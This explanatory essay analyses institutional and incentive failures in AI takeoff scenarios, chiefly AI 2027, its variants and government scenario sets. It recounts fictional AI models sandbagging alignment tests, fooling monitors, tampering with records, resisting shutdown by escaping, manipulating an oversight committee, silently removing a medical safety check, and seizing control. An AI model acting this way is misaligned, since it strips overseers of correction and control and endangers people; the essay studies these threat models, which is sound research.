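# Governance and incentive failures in scenarios of rapid AI capability growth

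## What these scenarios claim, and the terms needed to read them

Scenarios of rapid AI progress are detailed written accounts of how AI could go, within a few years, from helping human researchers to outperforming people at almost everything, and of what companies and governments would do in the meantime. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises. They illustrate a claim found in most of this literature, that the same AI systems would lead to different outcomes under different institutions.

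People inside the industry make the claim too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." and by the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed.

Few people would deny a weak form of this claim, that a careless company is more likely to have a disaster than a careful one. The claim that institutions account for most of the danger is more contentious. A sceptic can reply that if nobody knows how to control a system far cleverer than its makers, even the best-run company will fail, just later than the worst. The phrase "the same AI systems" is also a problem. Institutions determine how developers train a model and how long they test it, so different institutions would soon have different systems. The comparison works best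 from a fixed moment when a given model exists, some evidence about it has come in, and somebody has to decide what to do.

### Fast research, unintended aims

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. There are few of them, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), a set of futures for British policymakers, expects the market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030. The incentives of a handful of executives and officials therefore matter a lot. A developer's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. In *AI 2027*, the leading company, a fictional firm named OpenBrain, has rivals three to nine months behind it.

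Frontier developers already use AI to build AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models now produce most of the big AI companies' code, and that four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. If models take over more of the research itself, a loop can form in which each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, counting the time it spends waiting for experiments to run. The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into ability. The authors attribute about half of total progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power. So if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier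 of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter.

Even a very large multiplier runs into limits. Suppose that, with human researchers, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns and physical limits set in. Five to ten years of ordinary research would then take 18 to 37 days. Writers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and they disagree widely about its length. *AI 2027* says its own version could plausibly run about five times slower or faster.

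Takeoff is awkward for institutions because they do not speed up with the research. At a multiplier of 10, a rival two months behind is behind by twenty months of algorithmic research at the ordinary pace. If a regulator takes three months to answer a letter, the research advances in that time by as much as it ordinarily would in two and a half years.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers shape a modern model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. They draw up a document of goals and rules, train the model until its behaviour seems to match, and then look for cases where it does not. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a model that passes every honesty test may be honest in general, or training may have made it honest only about the sorts of things testers can check, and that researchers cannot yet read a model's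 internals well enough to tell which. Executives will therefore usually have a worrying test result with several possible interpretations rather than proof of danger, and the interpretation that prevails may depend on who gains from it.

A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go, while a forecast is a claim with a date or a probability that someone can later score. The Government Office for Science wrote scenarios without forecasting. It combined six uncertainties into five contrasting stories, did not estimate how likely each one is, and assumed no response from the UK government, so that officials could test policies against them. *AI 2027* tells a story and also aims for predictive accuracy. Its title is easy to misread because, at publication, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that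 matches people across most intellectual work), while their median dates were somewhat later.

A long scenario is almost sure to be wrong as a whole, even if each step is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, all ten happen about 11% of the time. A missed date is therefore weak evidence against a claim such as that rivalry shortens safety testing, which needs its own evidence.

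### Accident, misuse and structure

Much early writing on AI risk sorted harms into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm, for example by faking a voice or a video for a phishing attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories capture only the last step in the chain of causes. They added structural risk, which is harm caused by how a technology shapes the situation in which people compete and make decisions.

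Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines much easier to track, a state with purely defensive motives might fear losing its own and escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if every system worked as designed and no one using it had malicious intent. They admit that it remains to be seen how plausible this particular story is.

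They also trace causes in the other direction, from the situation to the system. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed brittle computer vision. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but these pressures led the engineers to disable a safeguard that worked.

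Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause is to imagine one person behaving differently and consider whether the risk would fall. If another engineer under the same pressure would probably have switched off the same brake, the pressure is the problem to address. The test has no clear cutoff, because most real disasters mix bad luck, bad judgement and bad incentives, and people can always argue about the proportions.

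An alternative classification, in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), divides risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, which is harm that emerges as AI spreads through society, such as a concentration of power. It treats races, corporate indifference and coordination failures as amplifiers that make all of these risks more likely and more severe. On this view, reliable alignment would remove much of the danger of a race, because there would be little underlying risk left to amplify. The deterrence example suggests that some danger would remain. Both classifications are useful for fast-takeoff scenarios, because in most of them rivalry causes harm by leading someone to deploy a misaligned system too soon.

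### One warning sign and three ways to mishandle it

Competitive pressure between developers, incentives inside a developer and weak public oversight are often all called "the race". An invented case helps to distinguish them. A firm uses a new model only for its own research, a practice known as internal deployment. Its testers find that the model deleted records of failed experiments in 11 of 2,000 runs. The cause might be a trivial bug, or the model might be hiding its mistakes. The firm's nearest rival is two months behind, and finding and fixing the cause would take three months, during which the firm would have to stop using the model.

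Suppose the firm is well run. The testers report what they found, and the chief executive believes them and would like to stop. But the repair would take three months, her lead is only two months, and she thinks the rival is less careful than she is, so she carries on. She is under competitive pressure, which is the gain an actor expects from moving faster than a rival, or the loss it expects from moving slower. If the rival's chief executive reasons the same way, both firms continue with models they do not trust, although each would have preferred that both stop. This is an incentive failure, in which everyone responds sensibly to their own rewards and the joint result is worse for all of them. A common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every developer at once, might help, but more honesty inside the firm would not. A longer lead or a quicker repair might also help. If the repair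 took six weeks, she could stop and still be ahead.

Incentives inside a firm can fail even when it has no rival. Suppose testers report "deleted records of failed experiments" to a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date, and he summarizes the finding as "minor logging inconsistencies, under review". His superior, who has promised the board a result by spring, does not ask about it. The chief executive would have stopped the work but never hears of the finding. A treaty among developers would not help this firm. It needs a way for testers to reach the top without going through people who would lose by the news, and someone with the authority to halt the work whose pay does not depend on the launch.

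Weak oversight is a governance failure in which the bodies meant to set or enforce limits lack the information, power, speed or will to do so. Suppose a chief executive knows all the relevant facts and decides to proceed, for whatever reason, and a public agency exists to catch such decisions. The agency may never learn of the decision, because the law requires a report only when a firm releases a model to the public. Or it may receive a report that only two staff members can understand, and its board may not meet for six weeks, by which time the model has helped to train its successor. The agency can fail in these ways even though it has no competitor and earns nothing from the launch. It lacks a rule requiring firms to report internal use, enough staff who understand the reports, and the power to act within days.

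In real cases these failures occur together, and people can use one to excuse another. The manager can blame the rival for his decision to soften the report, and a legislature can cite foreign competition as its reason for refusing the agency its powers. Uber's engineers felt both market and career pressure, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the regulators who are supposed to counter such pressures tend to be short of resources and competence. Carrying on is not always the wrong decision, however, since the 11 runs may have been a bug, and a careful firm that drops out may leave the field to a reckless one.

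### Where the scenarios come from

The current scenarios build fairly directly on one another. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In the first half of the essay, AI makes society much better at pursuing what it can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and the measures slowly diverge from what people care about. In the second half, training produces systems that seek influence. Behaving well under evaluation helps them gain it, so evaluations fail to remove them, and the systems cooperate until some shock leaves people unable to recover control. Rivalry plays a small part, since states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano presents both halves as what happens if nobody solves the technical problem of alignment, and expects that in a faster takeoff much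 the same problems would occur inside a single laboratory.

Christiano gave no dates or numbers. Kokotajlo (2021) remarked on this in *What 2026 looks like* and tried to do better. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He worked forwards to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. In his story, the United States and China compete over chips, and AI-boosted propaganda paralyses Western governments, but there is no catastrophe by the time the story breaks off.

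States became central to these scenarios in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series by a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, that the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought, and that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. In April 2025, *AI 2027* combined the race with the year-by-year method. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act as companies and governments) and on comments from more than 100 readers. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

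Meanwhile, governments and think tanks were writing sets of scenarios. The Government Office for Science published a first set in April 2025 and a second in June 2026. Only one of the five scenarios in the second set, "Take-Off", resembles *AI 2027*. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers give safety low priority as they race.

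*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the same group as *AI 2027*, offers advice rather than a prediction. It describes an international agreement that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. It shares a good deal with Aschenbrenner's account, including fast automation, an unsolved control problem and a close, dangerous rivalry with China. But Aschenbrenner concluded that the free world has to win the race, while *AI 2040* concludes that governments have to call it off.

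By late 2026 developers were facing decisions much like the invented firm's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. These accounts show that people inside the companies are now arguing about whether to stop, though anonymous fears do not establish that the models are dangerous.

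Six days after that report, Amodei announced some pacing at Anthropic, meaning a deliberate slowing of capability research so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a law that would make Anthropic and its competitors wait 60 to 90 days. The difference would fit a company that is willing to slow down but reluctant to do so alone, though it would also fit a short trial before a longer rule.

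## AI 2027, decision by decision

The central decision in *AI 2027* is also whether to stop using a model that its makers do not trust while rivals carry on. In the story, a committee votes on this in October 2027. Earlier decisions, starting in 2026, determine how much the committee knows and how freely it can act, and most of them look defensible at the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measurable progress at about 65% of the story's pace, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI's speed-up of research may be running five months ahead of the story.

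### A theft, and the decisions before it

In early 2026 OpenBrain, the leading company, has about 3,000 employees, roughly 5% of whom work on security. Its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic research 50% faster. OpenBrain's executives know that a thief who took the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, would get nearly the same speedup, and that their defences would not keep out a determined state. The security staff are highly capable, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the company mostly blocks them from introducing policies that could slow research. Tighter security would immediately slow OpenBrain relative to its competitors, while the harm from a theft is uncertain and much of it would fall on other people.

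By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, though nobody knows whether it would try. The executives decide not to release it. They present this as the responsible choice, but it also suits them, because they want the model for their own research and further training is still improving it quickly. Besides Chinese spies, only 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Of the 200, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 work on alignment. Five of the 50 officials come from the government's AI Safety Institute.

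OpenBrain cites its model's danger as a reason both to withhold the model from the public and to tell the public nothing about it. Withholding it is easy to defend, but OpenBrain still uses the model internally to speed up AI research, which is the use that had worried safety researchers most. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the British learn nothing about a model used only internally.

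OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the White House and the Department of Defense in February. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, the only branch of government that could stop it. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. A staffer drafts a memo for the President with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President knows that the model is nearly as good a hacker as the best humans and that thousands of copies can run at once. He defers to advisers from the tech industry, who have companies to lose and say that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". With an apparent military advantage also at stake, he puts off any major step and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

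"AI 2027" doesn't show that nationalisation would have gone better. The security requirements are probably the useful part of the President's response, but they come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its leading company, DeepCent, has been running about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leaders believe they can steal a major model only once before OpenBrain tightens its defences, and they had been weighing whether to take Agent-2 or wait for a better model. After the theft, the President orders cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

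Later that spring, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' outside connections. "AI 2027" estimates that this makes another such theft much harder, with a "relatively low penalty to progress". Closing the connections in February might have achieved less, because the measure works partly through the newer model's much larger file size. Even so, the estimate suggests that some of the protection the security team could not get would not have slowed progress much.

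### Who has to prove what

In March OpenBrain changes how its models reason, because the new method makes the next model, Agent-3, far more capable. Earlier models worked through hard problems in written English, which staff could read. The new method lets a model pass long strings of numbers back to itself instead. These could carry over a thousand times more information than words, but people cannot read them. *AI 2027* says in an appendix that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

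The alignment staff then try to work out what Agent-3's goals are. They disagree about whether it tries to follow instructions, seeks whatever its training rewarded, or does something else. Before its honesty training, the model sometimes invents data. The rate of such incidents falls as training goes on, but this may only mean that Agent-3 has become better at lying. Management says it takes the concerns seriously and has a team looking into them. It argues that present methods seem to work, so the burden of proof is on the "naysayers".

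This rule matters more than any single test result because nearly all the evidence in the story is ambiguous, so whoever has to prove their case will lose. If OpenBrain had to show that a model was safe before giving it more to do, the same results would have delayed the work. But no test available in the story could clear a model that really was safe, so a company that strictly followed that requirement might leave a useful system idle for a long time.

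Two later decisions make it harder for doubts to spread. The defence contract requires security clearances, and in May OpenBrain uses the clearance process to sideline or fire some staff, including AI safety sympathizers it fears might become whistleblowers. The process misses one spy. In July the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They would obviously benefit from it, and the President, already committed to OpenBrain, does not act.

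In August the President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, asks whether the AIs might be doing the same. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. He has no independent source with enough access to contradict the company. The same month his diplomats consider what a treaty with China might look like, but the government prefers to extend its lead, and China's overtures fail.

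### The memo, the leak and the vote

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they produce a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4's training rewarded succeeding at hard tasks and appearing honest, and it has come to care about the tasks and treat everything else as a nuisance. It secretly intends to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

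Agent-4 conceals its misalignment imperfectly. When testers add random noise to the model, its results on some alignment tasks improve, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity keep raising alarms about deception and takeover. The company has also built deliberately misaligned models and found that its methods could not reliably detect or correct the misalignment. Each finding has an innocent interpretation. The monitoring tools are prone to false alarms, and an experiment on a different model cannot show that Agent-4 is misaligned.

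The alignment researchers set all this out in a memo. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and build a successor that people can understand, even if it is weaker. The executives are interested, but they keep Agent-4 running because the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is only two months behind, and they fear that pausing alone would give China the lead "and with it, control over the future".

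A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the public learns of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments learn that the Americans had been showing them obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins the call. The White House is worried about the model, lost jobs and OpenBrain's growing power. It considers replacing the company's chief executive, drops the idea after employees protest, and sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. Some members are therefore judging their own project, and they would lose influence as well as time if it slowed down.

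The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise: continuing at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and its leaders too readily believe that the problem is solved.

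In the other ending the vote is 6–4 to slow down, so two members' votes account for the whole difference between the two futures. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the first branch, so the story does not really explain why the votes differ. It is better read as claiming that the decision could go either way.

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and the company puts it to work internally. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people, and it now shapes the committee's decisions by making sure that members see reassuring evidence but nothing alarming.

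In November China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. He fears American power, and his own safety experts have made him fear misalignment too. Most of the American public favours talks. DeepCent is now three months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees. In September the executives had argued that they could not stop alone because the rival was too close. Under the treaty both sides would stop, but the executives now object because they are ahead, so a longer lead would not have led them to pause. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

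### The slowdown ending

When the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. They question separate copies of the model about the same research, and the contradictory answers reveal that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it meant to use in shaping its successor. The leadership shuts Agent-4 down only after learning this. AI 2027 remarks that most people would have needed far less evidence.

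OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but the researchers can see how from its reasoning and would notice any plotting. It makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so DeepCent begins to catch up. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The five companies' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project.

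By December DeepCent has caught up, so those who opposed a pause were right that it would sacrifice the lead. But OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's computing power and slowly pulls ahead again. AI 2027 thus depicts a lead that the United States could lose and regain, which weakens the argument that won the vote in the race ending. The method is still dangerous because it leaves a small committee in command of an obedient superintelligence.

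*AI 2027* recommends neither ending. Its appendices reject many of the choices in both branches, though they favor slowing down over racing, and say that the happier ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they hope none of it happens. Their recommendation, *AI 2040*, would have several companies in several countries advance slowly and in the open, whereas the slowdown ending has a single merged project. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about everything except the weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

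### Which steps need a misaligned system

The table sorts the steps of the race ending by what each one needs to push events towards disaster. A step counts as needing a misaligned system if it would do little harm with a model that behaved as its makers intended. AI 2027 does not sort its plot this way, and some of the table's entries are debatable.

| Step | What it needs | What would break the chain |
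|---|---|---|
| Company blocks security measures (early 2026) | Institutional failure | A security chief with authority to delay research |
| Only 250 people know about Agent-2 (January 2027) | Institutional failure | A duty to report internal use, and more outside experts with access |
| President puts off action on the memo (February) | Institutional failure | Advice from people with no stake in the companies, and earlier security rules |
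| China steals Agent-2 (February) | Institutional failure | Defences against states before the model exists |
| OpenBrain adopts unreadable reasoning (March) | Both | Keeping reasoning in English and accepting slower progress |
| Doubters carry the burden of proof (April) | Both | A rule that the company must show safety first |
| Executives set the misalignment memo aside (September) | Both | A stopping rule agreed before the evidence came in |
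| News of the memo comes out only through a leak (October) | Both | A protected route from researchers to officials |
| Committee votes 6–4 to continue (October) | Both | Two votes, or an outside investigation before the vote |
| Agent-5 controls what the committee sees (November) | Misaligned system | Shutting down Agent-4 before it designs a successor |
| President refuses China's offer (November) | Both | A pause that both sides can verify, and a President who hears from the doubters |
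| The AIs take over (by 2030) | Misaligned system | Probably nothing by this stage |

The four steps that need only an institutional failure would do some damage even if every model were perfectly obedient, because they give a rival a stolen model and turn a commercial contest into a military one. But they would not lead to a takeover unless Agent-4 were misaligned, which AI 2027 stipulates. The human decisions explain why nobody corrects the misalignment in time.

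However, they explain it only if someone notices the fault. AI 2027 considers it "very plausible" that in reality OpenBrain would not catch Agent-4. There would then be no memo, leak or vote, and even a wiser committee would have nothing to decide. The decisions in March and April would still matter, because readable reasoning makes detection more likely and a different burden of proof does not depend on detection. The slowdown ending also needs a technical solution within reach. OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028, about three months after the vote. If the work took three years, voting to slow down would only have been a first step.

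### The same story with two close rivals

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has no American competitor close enough to matter when the memo appears. Steven Veld wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in January 2026 for AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. In the variant, two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and China is about six months behind until it steals a model.

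The smaller lead most directly affects secrecy. OpenBrain could keep Agent-2 to itself because no competitor was about to take its customers. In the variant, the companies need revenue and investment to keep up, so they release powerful models early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software behind its medication system. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph finds that the model knew about the risk and did not mention it. The deaths and rising unemployment anger the public, and Congress requires developers to hand their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for national security tests. When the Agent-4 memo leaks in October, the public is already paying attention.

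Close rivals also give the government an alternative to the suspect model. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are hard to interpret, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with the record of its behaviour, but the government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. On that basis, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down and later moves most of the company's computing power to Elaris. In the original story, similar doubts did not persuade the committee to shut Agent-4 down.

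A stop comes more easily when the leader is only a month ahead, probably because OpenBrain's chief executive and the President care about different leads. The chief executive would lose the company's position to Elaris. The President would lose much less, because Elaris is also American and he can give it the computers. He worries about China, which moves ahead for a few weeks after the shutdown before the merged American project narrowly retakes the lead.

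The size of the lead hardly affects safety effort in Veld's variant. Veld expects a tighter race to push companies to devote less to alignment, but gives the effect little weight because OpenBrain already devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment in the original scenario. In the variant, OpenBrain is still at 3% by late summer, while Elaris devotes 7% and NeuroMorph goes from 4% to 9% after the deaths. The companies under the most pressure to catch up are therefore the more careful ones. Veld assumes this pattern, which could occur if customers value reliability.

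The theft of Agent-2 and the President's consolidation of computing power happen in both stories, so neither seems to depend on a wide lead. The variant also ends with a bargain between the rival AIs, much like the one in the slowdown ending. Veld says the resemblance surprised him, and admits that he took the device from the original.

The variant does not isolate the effect of the size of the lead, because Veld also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Either change might account for the President's decision. The largest extra change is that Agent-4 resists. Expecting a shutdown, it lets Chinese hackers steal it and later spreads to other countries, and more than a dozen of them start using it. It ends up with enough military leverage to bargain, and humanity and its aligned AI keep only a quarter of the resources of space.

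Kokotajlo, commenting on the variant for the AI Futures Project, accepts this as a criticism of his own slowdown ending, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" once people decide to switch it off. He thinks it would more realistically find a way to fight. If so, even the right vote in October may come too late, and more depends on the decisions about security and burden of proof that OpenBrain made months earlier, when no emergency was forcing it to act.

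## How the scenarios are built and how their forecasts have scored

Kokotajlo's team relied on objections like his complaint that Agent-4 gives up too easily when building *AI 2027*. They wrote the story from beginning to end, repeatedly asking what would happen next. Governments and think tanks more often list the major uncertainties and build scenarios from combinations of them, and some researchers run exercises in which people play presidents and chief executives. All three methods have produced stories in which institutions fail. Such a story is stronger evidence if the failure emerged from the exercise than if the writers assumed it at the start.

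### Asking what happens next

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. *AI 2027* says it was not written toward any particular ending. The hopeful branch was added only after the race ending was finished.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, described how the team built it. They forecast computing power early and copied the numbers into the story. For the AIs' goals, they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. Later, they forecast when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards. These forecasts had less influence because moving the takeoff to 2028 or halving its speed would have meant rewriting much of the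 story. Lifland says they mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The scenario's dates are therefore closer to informed judgement than to a model's output.

The team also did not always choose the most likely event at each point. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that some drastic event happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, although the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events, but recognises that critics can point to each one as improbable.

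On the largest questions, including how far governments would get involved, the team wrote what they thought most likely. The conduct of OpenBrain's executives and the President is therefore mostly the team's assumption. The team has some knowledge of the subject (Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI), but one with a higher opinion of governments would have written different scenes.

The method also tends to produce self-interested characters. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which recommends testing policies by writing them out as stories, counts it as a fault when an important actor ignores its incentives for no apparent reason. This is sensible when checking a plan, since a plan that needs everyone to be selfless will probably fail. But a writer who applies the rule strictly will rarely let an executive give up a lead on principle, although people do occasionally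 act that way.

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment takes longer to solve than the two or three months gained by the slowdown. They struggled to make it realistic because they could not find believable geopolitical assumptions that would give the company more time. Since they wanted this ending to work, their difficulty is some evidence that it is hard to reach, though it reflects only what they believed in 2024 and 2025. The same group later described a much longer delay in *AI 2040*, as a recommendation to governments rather than a prediction.

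A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine doubts that the writing was as open-ended as the team believes. The reviewer accepts that the team is well qualified to forecast capabilities, but thinks the story needs very generous assumptions and "reads more like a backwards rationalisation" for a sudden leap in AI. Both accounts could be right, because writers who work forwards without an ending in mind still know roughly what they expect and tend to keep the drafts that agree with it.

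### Combining uncertainties

For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science drew on more than 70 experts and picked out five factors that were both very important and very uncertain. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

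The 2026 set has a sixth factor because the office separated AI's effect on jobs from the extent of its use. The other four are AI's capability, who develops it and has access to it, security, and global cooperation. Each factor now has a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The choice of which five scenarios to publish therefore matters far more than the method of generating them.

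In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", two of the five scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In the first, international standards keep systems mostly secure, humans stay involved in most decisions and the labour market adapts. In the second, companies push humans out of most tasks, and much of the profit goes overseas. The two scenarios illustrate how similar AI could lead to different outcomes, but they do not show that it would, because officials chose the settings for cooperation, security and adoption in each.

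The fastest of the three trajectories contains only one scenario, "Take-Off", in which security and cooperation are both weak. No scenario combines equally fast progress with strong cooperation, so readers cannot use the set to judge how much difference better institutions would make when they might matter most. One of the office's key findings is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". The office deliberately left any British response out of the scenarios, so they provide no evidence of how likely British inaction is.

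*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. They vary in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and range from "Plateau", where AI hits technical limits, to a takeoff. The think tank started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, whether the United States and China have both launched large national projects to beat each other, and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to binding limits. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into ten main narratives, which they later revised.

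Several of their filters build institutional assumptions into the results. They excluded scenarios with an arms race between states but no automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a national security priority without such automation. They also excluded scenarios in which anyone can download powerful models but large-scale misuse does not follow, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. These choices are reasonable for preparing officials for trouble, but they mean that the number of the Centre's stories that go badly is not evidence of how likely bad outcomes are.

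The 25 original factors included whether a company had crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the safeguards that policy requires, and whether companies could protect their models from theft. The Centre left both out of the core nine because it considered them causes of other factors. The remaining questions cover rivalry and treaties fairly well, but none covers how a chief executive handles a tester's concerns.

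The researchers had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but outside experts suggested that states might settle into a long, tense standoff, and the arms race scenario now has an ending for each. The Centre invited no one with a direct industry affiliation. But the 20 experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the researchers modelled their work partly on *What 2026 looks like* and used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as a benchmark. If the same mechanism appears in both projects, it therefore has weaker support than if two independent teams had described it.

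### Who plays, and for what prize

In a tabletop exercise, the writers set the opening situation and the rules, and the players decide what to do. The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes players using cards and dice and acting as leaders of governments, including China's, and executives of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

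Between September 2020 and July 2024, the facilitators ran 43 games lasting almost 200 hours in total. They concluded that racing destabilised the simulated world even before anyone had built the most powerful systems. Good outcomes almost always needed cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but then struggled to make them hold, and cyberattacks or sudden crises could change the course of a game.

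All the main players in Intelligence Rising are trying to build radically transformative AI, so the rules already include a race. Axios therefore overstated the findings when it reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The results that the rules did not require are more informative. Players set up as rivals kept looking for agreements, and those agreements were fragile. Even these lessons rest on the judgement of three lead facilitators, which an independent party drew out with structured questions. A better test would run matched games under two different sets of rules and count how each one ended.

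The results also depend on who is playing. In one game of Intelligence Rising, five people played the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. The person playing China had experience with the game and opened with secret moves backed by large resources. By contrast, a participant in one of the AI Futures Project's games thought China could have been bolder. Neither game provides much evidence of how Chinese officials would act.

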